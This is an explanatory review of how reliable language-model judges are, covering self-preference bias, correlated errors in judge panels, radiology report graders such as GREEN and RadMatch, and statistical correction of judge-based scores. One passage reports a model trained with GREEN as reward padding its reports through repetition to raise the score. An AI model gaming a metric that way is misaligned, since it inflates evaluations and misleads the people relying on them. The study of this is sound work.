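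Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that rates its own answers highly may simply have written better ones. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 text-only questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, and Qwen 3.5 122B above only 30.2%. But the other judges also put Opus 5 first and Qwen near the bottom. Both models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by similar amounts (0.97 places for Opus 5 and 0.73 for Qwen). GPT-5.6 Sol had the strongest self-preference, with its answers receiving an average rank of about 4.7 from the other seven judges and 1.7 from itself.

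Differences in answer quality can also distort measurements of a judge's preference for its own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open text models from 2024. When the paper compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen appeared to have a bias of 16 percentage points and Yi none, because Qwen wrote better answers than Yi. When it instead compared different judges' support for the same family, the bias was 7.6 points for both.

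### How Philautia-Eval works

Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, applied this principle to images in April 2026. Their method, Philautia-Eval (from the Greek for self-love), has six steps:

1. Each of 12 models writes a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 photographs, which gives 54,000 captions.
2. Each model scores every caption from 0 to 100, once with ten human-written reference captions and once without. This gives 1,296,000 scores.
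3. For each pair of caption writer and judge, average the scores over all the photographs. Put the averages in a matrix with a row for each writer and a column for each judge.
4. Standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes differences in how lenient the judges are and how much of the scale they use.
5. Standardise each row in the same way. This removes differences in caption quality, as estimated by all the judges together.
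6. Read the diagonal, where each model judges its own captions. A positive value means that the model rated its captions more favourably than the judges did on average.

The table shows an invented example with three models. Each cell gives the average score, the value after standardising by judge, and the final value.

| Caption writer | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 → 1.22 → **0.71** | 60 → 0.71 → −1.41 | 80 → 1.22 → 0.71 |
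| Model B | 70 → 0 → 0.22 | 60 → 0.71 → **1.10** | 70 → −1.22 → −1.32 |
| Model C | 50 → −1.22 → −0.55 | 30 → −1.41 → −0.85 | 75 → 0 → **1.40** |

On average, Judge A gives its own captions 30 points more than it gives the others, Judge B gives its own 15 more, and Judge C gives its own no more. The final values show the most bias in C and the least in A, which is the reverse of the order these gaps suggest. No judge rates any captions above A's, so the high scores A gives its own captions are mostly deserved. Both other judges place C's captions last by a wide margin, but C places them in the middle.

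The second standardisation can exaggerate small differences between judges. In the example, the three judges nearly agree about A's captions after the first standardisation (1.22, 0.71 and 1.22), but dividing by that small spread turns a slight disagreement into a value of 0.71. The final value therefore measures how far a judge stands out from the others, not how many points it adds to its own score. Its maximum is √2 (1.41) for three judges and √11 (3.32) for twelve.

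### What the twelve models did

All twelve diagonal values were positive, both with and without reference captions. If the values were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of this would be 1 in 4,096 in each setting. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | With references | Without references |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
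| Molmo-7B-D | 2.62 | 0.86 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.36 | 1.26 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.19 | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 |

InternVL2.5-8B's value is close to the maximum, so it accounted for most of the disagreement about its own captions. Qwen2.5-VL's value of 0.49 is misleadingly low because LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen's captions so harshly (−3.25) that every other difference in the row looked small. Without LLaVA-1.5 in the matrix, Qwen's value is 0.93.

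Reference captions did not reliably reduce self-preference. Measured self-preference fell for some models and rose for others, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. A rise doesn't necessarily mean that the judge became more biased, because references may have brought the other judges into closer agreement, which would make the same bias stand out more.

Related models also tended to favour one another. Four of the twelve (Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision) use a Qwen language model, and 9 of their 12 ratings of one another were positive. If each rating were a coin toss, at least 9 would be positive about 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence by itself. But only one of the 495 possible groups of four had a higher count. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later LLaVA models, one of which reuses LLaVA-1.5's training data and the component that connects its image encoder to its language model. GPT-4o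 and DeepSeek-VL2 also strongly favoured each other, although they come from different companies, and Koyama and colleagues could not determine why.

### Familiar text or a repeated mistake

Koyama and colleagues suggest that this preference arises because a model tends to write text to which it assigns a high probability. That text is still probable when the same model acts as the judge, and earlier studies found that text-only judges give higher scores to such text. The captioning study did not test this explanation.

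Awuni and colleagues provide the best evidence that judges prefer answers from their own model family because those answers are familiar. They calculated how predictable each answer was to each judge, and found that the typical word fragment in an answer from the judge's own family was about twice as probable as one from another family. Adding this measure to their statistical model reduced the effect of family by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because some other feature of an answer may make it both predictable to the judge and good in the judge's view.

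Other results don't fit an explanation based on likelihood alone. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked only at the outputs most predictable to each judge, where self-preference should disappear under that explanation. The ratio was still 1.48 on coding tasks and 1.03 on health questions, where 1 means no preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), telling a judge that a text was its own changed the score for the same text.

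When grading answers about images, a judge may also favor its own answer because it misreads the image again in the same way. Gemini 2.5 Pro captioned one photograph as showing beehives and a beekeeper, but the photograph showed pieces of wood and no beekeeper. As a judge, Gemini gave this caption 100 out of 100, while most of the other judges scored it below their usual average. The high score may reflect a preference for the caption's wording, but it may also reflect a repeated misreading. Philautia-Eval can't distinguish between these causes. Rewriting every answer in a neutral style could reduce a preference for familiar wording but would not correct a repeated misreading.

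Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found a related problem in text-only studies. Judges grade badly on questions they can't answer themselves, and some of those bad verdicts happen to favour their own answers. When the researchers compared how each judge graded its own and another model's answers to such questions, only 51% of the earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant.

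### Limits of the captioning results

Koyama and colleagues studied one-sentence captions, and they note that their results do not directly show a bias in visual question answering. Lee and colleagues tested answers to questions about images and found that judges tended to give their own answers higher scores, but the comparison used average scores and did not control for answer quality.

The captioning models are also old or small. Ten of the twelve are open models with 4 to 28 billion parameters, and the other two are GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ansari and colleagues found that self-preference persisted in much newer models, though on medical text rather than images.

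Philautia-Eval doesn't report how many points the bias adds, but the original matrix gives the average for a group of models: the average score on the diagonal minus the average score off it. Every model appears equally often as writer and judge in both averages, so differences in judges' leniency and caption quality cancel out. In the three-model example, the averages are 75 on the diagonal and 60 off it, so judges add an average of 15 points to their own captions relative to other models' captions.

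*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) used this calculation to reanalyse an experiment in which five older language models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions. The models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than other models' text, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The experiment was large enough to almost certainly detect a 5-point preference. In a similar test, adding models would improve the chance of detection more than adding choices per pair. By Żatuchin's estimate, ten models with 200 choices per pair have a 92% chance of detecting a 5-point preference, compared with 81% for five models with 1,000 choices per pair.

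In the same experiment, all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones 77 to 95% of the time, while people chose them only 36% of the time. A matrix of models can miss a preference that every judge shares, because the calculation treats it as a difference in quality. Koyama and colleagues had no human scores for their 54,000 captions, so they could not check for a shared preference.

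To control for answer quality, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a separate "gold" judgment of each answer's quality from the judge's score. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracts human scores and then the average deviation of judges from other families. It found no significant family preference in any of the three families it tested, with estimates between −0.035 and 0.028 standard deviations. Automated judges therefore don't always show self-preference, and a result from one task can't replace a test on another.

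### Pomms, an average of several judges

Koyama and colleagues propose a remedy called Pomms, which combines the scores of several judges. They chose the judges and their weights using captions that people had scored. The table compares GPT-4o with two versions of Pomms on self-preference and on agreement with people (Kendall's tau-b rank correlation, multiplied by 100).

| Judge | Agreement on Nebula | Agreement on Flickr8k-Expert | Self-preference |
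|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.1 | 61.5 | 1.08 |
| GPT-4o, InternVL2.5 and Eagle2 | 56.6 | 62.7 | 0.45 |
| The same three, LLaVA-OneVision and DeepSeek-VL2 | 56.4 | 59.0 | 0.15 |

The researchers recommend the five-model version because its self-preference is closest to zero. They describe its agreement with people as comparable to GPT-4o's, though it was 0.3 higher on one set and 2.5 lower on the other. The three-model version agreed with people more than GPT-4o did on both sets and needs fewer calls than the five-model version, so it looks like the better choice.

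Pomms's low self-preference is also less impressive than it seems. Philautia-Eval measures how far a judge departs from the average of the judges, and Pomms is a weighted average of judges, so it would score near zero even if all its members overrated the same captions. Two of its five members, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision, use Qwen language models, and two others, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, favour each other.

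### Why several judges can amount to one or two

A panel helps most when its members make different mistakes. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation *r*, the panel carries about as much information as this number of independent judges:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of text answers. Each judge was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than a single judge. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much either. Across a larger set of frontier judges, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

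Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the same pattern with nine models from seven families. Together, the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges on a test of textual reasoning. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

Models that read images share errors too. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) had 17 models from eight families answer visual questions. Correctness correlated at 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between models of different families, which made the 17 models equivalent to about three independent voters. On 2.5% of the questions in one dataset, the most accurate model was right but the majority outvoted it. Giving each family one vote corrected the result on about a quarter of those questions, but it introduced slightly more errors on the other questions than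 it fixed. These models were answering questions, not grading, but a judge that misreads an image in the same way as the model it grades is likely to accept the resulting mistake.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for other models. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one that supplied the key, especially those from the same company, because they often chose the same wrong answers. The answers were only letters, so a preference for style played no part in the inflation.

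Adding weaker judges can make a panel more independent without making it more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined five small open models with six frontier models, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three frontier models alone.

### A design rule and a check

The judge should come from a family with no model in the comparison. Models from different companies can share a base model, as the Qwen-based models show, so it is worth checking each competitor's documentation for its base model and for training data written by the judge. Hiding the models' names is sensible but does little to reduce self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15.

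A second judge from another outside family should grade the same answers. If the two judges rank the models differently, the ranking depends on the judge. Even if they agree, they may share an error, so people need to grade a sample of answers from every model compared.

*VRIQ* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, shows why the sample must cover every model. Its judge, GPT-5.2, checked whether five models had described the puzzles correctly. It accepted 92% of GPT-4o's descriptions and 86% of Claude Opus 5's, although Opus 5 solved more puzzles. GPT-4o may have written better descriptions, or the judge may have favoured a model from its own family, though it accepted only 85% of the descriptions from GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. A single agreement figure for all five models combined couldn't show which explanation is right. The benchmark reports a separate calibration of its judge.

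The most useful comparison is how often each judge accepts answers that people rejected. Comparing overall scores can mislead, since a judge that is equally lenient towards everyone will inflate a weak model's score more than a strong one's. Suppose people graded 200 answers from each of two models and rejected 60 from each:

| Judge | Model X's wrong answers accepted | Model Y's wrong answers accepted |
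|---|---|---|
| From X's family | 30 of 60 | 18 of 60 |
| From an unrelated family | 19 of 60 | 18 of 60 |

The judge from X's family accepts 50% of X's wrong answers and 30% of Y's. The unrelated judge treats the two models almost equally, so the gap is probably not just because X's mistakes are harder to spot. If the unrelated judge had accepted as many of X's wrong answers as the family judge did, there would be no sign of a family preference. The same comparison on the answers that people accepted will show whether the family judge is also less likely to reject X's correct answers.

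With 60 wrong answers from each model, the 95% interval for the 20-point difference runs from about 3 to 37 points. A sample this size can reveal a strong preference, but a 5-point preference could easily go unnoticed, and it could still reverse the ranking of two closely matched models.

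## How judges compare with radiologists on radiology reports and answers

Researchers have compared automated judges with expert graders most directly in radiology. Models can now draft reports from scans, and most archived scans already have a radiologist's report that can serve as the reference. Most judges in this field compare the model's text with the radiologist's, without access to the scan.

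### Comparing two reports finding by finding

Older measures counted the words or disease labels that two reports share. GREEN, which Ostmeier and colleagues introduced in 2024, has a language model list the matching findings and count the errors. The errors fall into six categories: a false finding, a missing finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference doesn't make, and a missing change since an earlier scan. The score is the number of matched findings divided by the sum of matched findings and clinically significant errors. A report with six matches and two significant errors scores 6/8, or 0.75.

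Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) note in *RadMatch* that when another group used GREEN as a training reward, the model's reports grew up to 2.5 times longer, mostly through repetition. A likely reason is that a repeated correct finding can count as another match, which moves the score towards 1.

Their own method, RadMatch, counts only errors, so padding doesn't help. It works in four steps:

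1. A language model splits each report separately into single findings, including normal ones such as "no pneumothorax". It labels each finding critical, urgent, notable or routine.
2. The model matches findings that concern the same organ and the same abnormality, even when the reports contradict each other about it.
3. Fixed rules and the model grade each match on ten attributes, such as side, severity and size. A difference that would change the patient's treatment or follow-up makes the match incorrect, while a smaller one makes it partly correct.
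4. The program counts the errors and keeps a separate count of the significant ones, meaning all those above routine.

The table shows how this works on a scan ordered to rule out a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung.

| Radiologist's report | Generated report | Verdict | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pulmonary embolism | Not mentioned | Missing | Critical |
| Moderate pulmonary oedema | No pulmonary oedema | Incorrect | Urgent |
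| Not mentioned | Pneumonia in the right middle lobe | Unsupported | Urgent |
| Moderate pleural effusions on both sides | Small effusion on the right, moderate on the left | Partly correct | Notable |
| Stable wear in the spine | Worsening wear in the spine | Incorrect | Routine |

RadMatch counts four errors, three of them significant. It counts the contradiction about oedema as one error, whereas a method that didn't match the two statements would count two, a missing finding and an invented one. Leaving out "no pulmonary embolism" is critical only because the doctor asked about it, and on another scan the same omission might not count at all.

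### How closely the counts follow the radiologists' counts

Researchers usually measure agreement here with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.79 means the judge and the radiologists put about 90% of pairs of reports in the same order, and a tau of 0.40 means 70%.

Corbière and colleagues used four sets of reports that radiologists had marked for errors. ReXVal pairs each of 50 chest radiograph reports with four reports retrieved from an archive. RadEvalExpert has 624 chest radiograph reports written by three models, and RadPref has 200 chest reports in pairs. For the fourth set, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite each of 100 chest or abdominal CT reports in three versions, with up to seven planted errors. Two radiologists who didn't know about the planted errors then read each version.

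| Reports | Errors counted | Between radiologists | RadMatch | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | All | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| RadPref | All | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| RadPref | Significant | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| RadEvalExpert | Significant | – | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Body CT | Significant | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Body CT | All | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.16 |

RadMatch almost reaches the human ceiling on ReXVal but not on RadPref. Its score of 0.52 on RadEvalExpert is partly due to the choice of scans, because a complicated scan gives every model more chances to make mistakes. When the researchers compared only reports on the same scan, RadMatch's lead over CRIMSON, another recent judge, shrank from 0.27 to 0.10.

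On body CT, RadMatch agrees with the radiologists about significant errors slightly more than they agree with each other (0.45 versus 0.40), but only because the radiologists agree so little, and the confidence intervals overlap. Of the errors they found, the radiologists called just 29% significant, although the researchers had meant every planted error to be significant. On all errors, the radiologists agree with each other much more, and RadMatch falls well short of that agreement.

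Another result in the same study weakens the case for such an elaborate procedure. The researchers gave the judge model both reports and asked it, in a single call, to count the significant errors. This count did about as well as RadMatch on ReXVal (0.81) and RadEvalExpert (0.56). On all errors in the body CT reports, it reached 0.66, close to the radiologists' 0.69. The model could therefore match the radiologists' counts more closely than it did under RadMatch's rules. However, the single call did not separate significant errors from the rest, and it produces no list of findings for a person to check.

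The judge in these tests was Gemma 4 31B, an open model that runs on two consumer graphics cards. Replacing it with a stronger model made little difference. Six judges, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, scored between 0.79 and 0.82 on ReXVal. A very small medical model, MedGemma 1.5 4B, scored only 0.17 on significant errors in the body CT reports.

Three radiologists also reviewed RadMatch's individual decisions on 60 scans. They confirmed 98.5% of the matches and 93.6% of the errors, but they downgraded 25 of the 100 errors it had labeled significant. These percentages are probably too high, because the radiologists saw each decision before giving their own, as reviewers do in RADPEER.

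### Other scan types and body regions

Most tests of these judges use chest radiographs. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the results carry over to RaTE-Eval, a set of report passages covering nine types of imaging and 22 body regions. Experts had rated the quality of each of the 444 test passages from 0 to 5.

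The researchers also proposed a new judge prompt, VERT. With VERT, the model counts the same errors as in GREEN but then gives an overall accuracy score itself, whereas GREEN calculates the score with a formula. Of the ten models, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation with the experts, at 0.46. The table shows VERT's results with GPT-4.1 on each type of scan.

| Type of scan | Report pairs | Kendall's tau |
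|---|---|---|
| CT | 62 | 0.56 |
| Radiograph | 36 | 0.53 |
| MRI | 84 | 0.46 |
| Ultrasound | 76 | 0.43 |
| MR angiography | 38 | 0.38 |
| CT angiography | 64 | 0.36 |

By body region, the correlation was 0.65 for the spine, 0.49 for the abdomen and 0.39 for the arm. With so few reports of each type, differences of 0.1 or even 0.2 could be due to chance. A low value may also reflect low agreement among radiologists on those reports. The results are a reason to test a judge on the kinds of scans it will grade, but they don't justify trusting it on CT and distrusting it on ultrasound.

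The method of turning a judge's output into a score made a larger difference. On the chest reports in RadEvalExpert, where radiologists had counted errors, the sum of GREEN's error counts with GPT-4.1 mini had a correlation of 0.56 with the radiologists' counts. GREEN's usual score, calculated from the same output, had a correlation of 0.33. On RaTE-Eval, where experts had scored overall quality, the correlation was 0.20 for the sum of errors and 0.42 for the usual score. GREEN may therefore have done worse than RadMatch partly because its usual score, a fraction, was compared with a count of errors.

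Bologna and colleagues also planted one to three errors of a single kind in each report. The judges found most of the invented findings, but they undercounted missing findings when a report had more than one. On reports with natural errors, most judges counted too many errors when radiologists had found fewer than six and too few when radiologists had found more. A judge like this can rank reports fairly well even though its error counts are wrong.

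More reasoning often lowered a judge's correlation with the experts. With the GREEN prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 had a correlation of 0.45 at low reasoning effort and 0.20 at high effort. Training a judge on expert scores helped, but only on similar material. A version of Qwen3-30B trained on RaTE-Eval correlated at 0.58 with the experts there, the best result in the study, but at 0.19 on RadEvalExpert's chest reports.

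### Short answers and diagnoses

Grading a short answer should be easier than grading a report, since there is only one claim to compare. *RadImageNet-VQA* (Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues, 2026) used Mistral Large 2.1, a late-2024 model, to grade free-text answers about CT and MRI images. The judge received the question, the reference answer and the answer to be graded, but not the image. Two reviewers graded 380 of the answers without knowing the judge's verdicts. Its verdicts matched theirs on 90.6% of these answers, with a kappa of 0.72.

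The 90.6% average combines two different tasks. On questions about which body part an image shows, the judge agreed with each reviewer 94% of the time. On questions about disease, it agreed with one reviewer 81% of the time and with the other 77%. About three-quarters of the sample must have concerned body parts to produce that average.

Disease answers may be harder to grade because many reference labels are vague. If the reference is "intra-articular abnormality" (something wrong inside a joint) and the model names a specific injury, a grader can't tell from the text alone whether the model is right. Reviewers could mark an answer as more precise than the reference, and the researchers counted those answers as correct, even though the extra detail may be wrong and can only be checked against the image.

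The weakness matters most on free-text questions about disease, the hardest part of the benchmark. The twelve tested models scored between 10% and 31% on these questions, and most were within a few points of one another. A judge that disagrees with people on about a fifth of such answers can't reliably rank models that close together.

*Benchmarking the diagnostic performance of open source LLMs* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3-70B as a judge of diagnoses. For each of 1,933 cases from Eurorad, a teaching library, sixteen models read the patient history and a written description of the images, and each suggested three diagnoses. The judge decided whether the true diagnosis was among the three. Radiologists checked 140 of its verdicts and found 123 correct, or 88% (95% interval 82% to 93%).

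The three radiologists all graded the same 20 responses and agreed on every one. The researchers took this as complete consensus among experts, but with so few responses, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 17%. That is higher than the judge's error rate of 12%, so the sample is too small to show how far the judge falls short of the radiologists' agreement with each other.

Llama-3-70B, the judge, was also one of the sixteen models, so it graded its own diagnoses. It came second with 73%, behind GPT-4o with 80% and well ahead of the next open model with 63%. The check on 140 responses doesn't show whether it graded its own diagnoses more leniently. The researchers widened their confidence intervals to allow for the judge's mistakes, which helps with random errors but not with errors that favour one model.

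### The same judge on different criteria

A single agreement figure can also hide large differences between criteria. In *Evaluation of radiology residents' reporting skills using large language models*, Atsukawa, Tatekawa and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 100 draft reports by trainee radiologists and the final versions approved by senior radiologists. The model had to identify which of six kinds of change the senior radiologists had made. Two radiologists did the same task independently. The table shows kappa for each pair of raters.

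| Change to the draft | Between radiologists | GPT-4o and radiologist 1 | GPT-4o and radiologist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added a missing finding | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Deleted a finding | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Added a negative finding, such as "no metastases" | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Corrected the wording | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Corrected the interpretation or diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
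| Proposed further tests or treatment | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

GPT-4o did best on changes that add or remove a whole statement, and worse when it had to decide whether new wording changed the meaning. The radiologists found none of the criteria very difficult, so unclear instructions can't explain the gap.

*Use of large language models for providing automated feedback* (Al-Mashhadani, Ajaz and colleagues, 2026), a review of seven studies, summarises these results with kappas of 0.72 for missing findings and 0.29 for interpretation. Agreement was lower on interpretation, but 0.29 is the lower of two values. GPT-4o agreed with one radiologist on 80 of the 100 reports and with the other on 84, a difference of four reports that raised kappa from 0.29 to 0.43.

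The best judge also varied with the criterion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was far worse than GPT-4o at recognising added findings (0.15 against 0.72 with radiologist 1) but better at recognising corrected wording (0.51 against 0.41). All the models in this study date from 2024.

### High agreement when almost every answer is correct

In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) had three models answer simulated patients' questions about radiology reports. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers as 1 (inaccurate), 2 (ambiguous or incomplete) or 3 (accurate). Three radiologists independently graded 1,200 of these answers, and a panel of four then decided the final grades. Gemini's agreement with the individual radiologists, measured by AC1, was 0.88 to 0.89, and its grades matched the panel's on 90.5% of answers.

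| | Panel: 1 | Panel: 2 | Panel: 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: 1 | 3 | 3 | 11 | 17 |
| Judge: 2 | 0 | 16 | 88 | 104 |
| Judge: 3 | 2 | 10 | 1,067 | 1,079 |
| Total | 5 | 29 | 1,166 | 1,200 |

Chance agreement here is 0.876, which gives:

kappa = (0.905 − 0.876) / (1 − 0.876) = 0.23

The AC1 that Shin and colleagues reported does not show how little the judge contributes. A judge that gave every answer a 3 would agree with the panel 97.2% of the time and have an AC1 of 0.97, which is higher than Gemini's AC1 of 0.90 against the panel, calculated from the same counts.

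The panel found 34 answers inaccurate or incomplete. The judge flagged 22 of them (65%, with a 95% interval from 48% to 79%). It also flagged 99 answers that the panel considered accurate, so more than four in five of its flags were false alarms. The judge graded 90% of the answers as accurate, compared with 97% for the panel.

The paper calls its "critical miss rate" of 0.17% negligible. This is the share of all 1,200 answers that the panel graded 1 and the judge graded 3, the top grade. But the panel graded only five answers 1, and the judge graded two of those 3. Five answers are far too few to estimate how often the judge would miss a dangerous mistake.

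Even the agreement with the panel may be too high, and it isn't an independent test of the judge, because the panel read the judge's scores and reasons before settling disputed answers. The radiologists had initially disagreed on 65 answers, and they adopted the judge's reasoning in about 90% of them. Sometimes this clearly improved the grade. For example, one answer told a patient that there were "no serious fractures" although the report described four broken ribs, and the radiologists changed their grades from 2, 3 and 3 to three 1s.

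### Scores, pairs and pass-or-fail checks

*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, November 2026) tested six open models that graded German hospital texts in three formats. Experts had already graded the same texts. The researchers then picked a well-performing judge for each format and calculated how many decisions would change if it replaced the experts. The table gives the range of agreement across judges, measured with AC1 or, for ordered scores, its variant AC2.

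| Format | Texts | Agreement with experts | Effect of replacing the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for each criterion | Summaries of medical reports and nursing notes | 0.62–0.87 | 57% of scores change |
| Pairwise comparison | Discharge summaries | 0.20–0.50 | 42% of winners change |
| Pass or fail | Letters to cancer patients | 0.52–0.88 | The judge misses 10% of serious errors |

Agreement on scoring is high even though many decisions change, because the agreement coefficient gives most of the credit for a near miss. On a five-point scale, the chosen judge, gpt-oss-120b, rated report summaries an average of 1.3 points too high for succinctness. It also rated them too high for accuracy and too low for thoroughness. Someone who used these scores to choose a model would have different priorities from the experts.

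Pairwise comparison did worst here, although Khan and colleagues found it the most sensitive format for image-grounded answers. Many of the discharge pairs compared a human-written summary with a model's. In these, the experts preferred the human summary 85% of the time, while the judge preferred it only 66% of the time and never declared a tie. Swapping the order of the two texts reversed 17 to 34% of verdicts, depending on the judge.

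On the pass-or-fail checks, the judge that caught the largest share of serious errors (90%) had the lowest agreement score, an AC1 of 0.52, because it also raised many false alarms. The worst judge at catching them found only 13%. A hospital choosing a safety check by AC1 would reject the judge that missed the fewest serious errors.

Each format used different texts, so the audit can't show that the format caused these differences. Still, its results suggest that a good result in one setting is weak evidence of a good result in another. The effect of prompts also varied by format. Detailed rules for each criterion made all six models' scores less accurate but helped four of them find more errors in the pass-or-fail checks.

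### Errors in the reference report

Almost all the judges in these studies treat a radiologist's report or diagnosis as the truth. If the report leaves out a small nodule, the judge counts an unsupported finding against a model that correctly describes it, but no error against a model that also misses it. A model can therefore score better by repeating the radiologist's oversight than by correcting it. The repeat readings of head CT scans showed that such oversights are common enough to matter.

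How much a judge's errors affect a benchmark depends on how large the differences between models are. Corbière and colleagues compared 13 models that write CT reports with a fixed text describing every patient as normal. In 38 of 41 tests, the model's reports had significantly more serious errors than the fixed text. Some of the findings that the judge, RadMatch, marked as unsupported may have been real, but on two of the four datasets, 43 to 69% of the best model's unsupported findings would have to be real for it to match the fixed text. Some invented findings were obvious from the text alone. For example, the model Merlin reported a previous hysterectomy in 86% of the patients whose reference report described a prostate.

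A difference of a few points between two good models is much less reliable, because omissions in the reference could account for all of it. Agreement with radiologists doesn't remove this doubt, because the radiologists who counted errors for ReXVal, RadEvalExpert and the body CT reports also compared each text with the reference. A judge can therefore match them closely and still be wrong wherever the reference is wrong.

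## Correcting a reported score for the judge's errors

The share of answers a judge accepts can be far from the share that is correct. In the earlier example, three judges put GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy at 63 to 77% instead of 47%. Anyone who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can estimate the share correct from the share accepted, but the uncertainty in that estimate is often much larger than the differences between models that benchmarks report.

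### From the raw score to the true accuracy

Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.60, like the one in the 200-answer table used earlier to calculate kappa. Give it 1,000 answers, of which 600 are correct. It accepts 540 of the correct answers and 160 of the 400 incorrect ones, so the raw score is 70% although the true accuracy is 60%. In general:

raw score = sensitivity × accuracy + (1 − specificity) × (1 − accuracy)

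| True accuracy | Raw score | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | +20 |
| 60% | 70% | +10 |
| 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 95% | 87.5% | −7.5 |

At a true accuracy of 80%, the judge wrongly rejects 80 answers in 1,000 and wrongly accepts 80, so the raw score is also 80%. A team that checked the judge only on a model with that accuracy might conclude that the judge's scores need no correction. But the same judge would overstate the accuracy of models below 80% and understate that of models above it. It would also shrink differences, so a real improvement from 60% to 80% would appear as a rise from 70% to 80%.

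Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 for a similar problem in epidemiology, where a screening test misses some cases of a disease and gives some false alarms. To derive it, collect the terms that contain the accuracy:

raw score = (1 − specificity) + accuracy × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Then solve for the accuracy:

accuracy = (raw score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

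For the judge above, a raw score of 70% corrects to (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.50 = 60%.

### How many answers people need to grade

The correction is exact only if the two error rates are exact, and in practice they come from a calibration set of limited size. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance that allows for this:

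variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + a² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)²

Here p is the raw score, a is the corrected accuracy, se is the judge's sensitivity and sp is its specificity. The judge alone grades n test answers, and the calibration set contains m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect answers.

Suppose the test set has 1,000 answers and the calibration set is the 200-answer table, with 160 correct answers and 40 incorrect ones. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.00021, 0.00096 and 0.00020. Their sum divided by 0.25 is 0.0055, so the standard error is 0.074 and the corrected score is 60% plus or minus about 15 points.

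About 70% of that variance comes from the 40 incorrect answers. Grading 100 answers of each kind instead would narrow the interval to about 12 points either way, with the same number of human grades. Starting from 160 correct and 40 incorrect answers, adding one incorrect answer reduces the variance about 19 times as much as adding one correct answer. Using ten times as many test answers would narrow the interval only from 14.5 to 13.5 points either way.

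Lee and colleagues recommend grading a pilot set with about ten answers of each kind, then using the judge's error rates on it to choose the split. For the final interval, they also add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate, which makes the interval more reliable when the calibration set is small. In the example, the interval runs from 44% to 73%.

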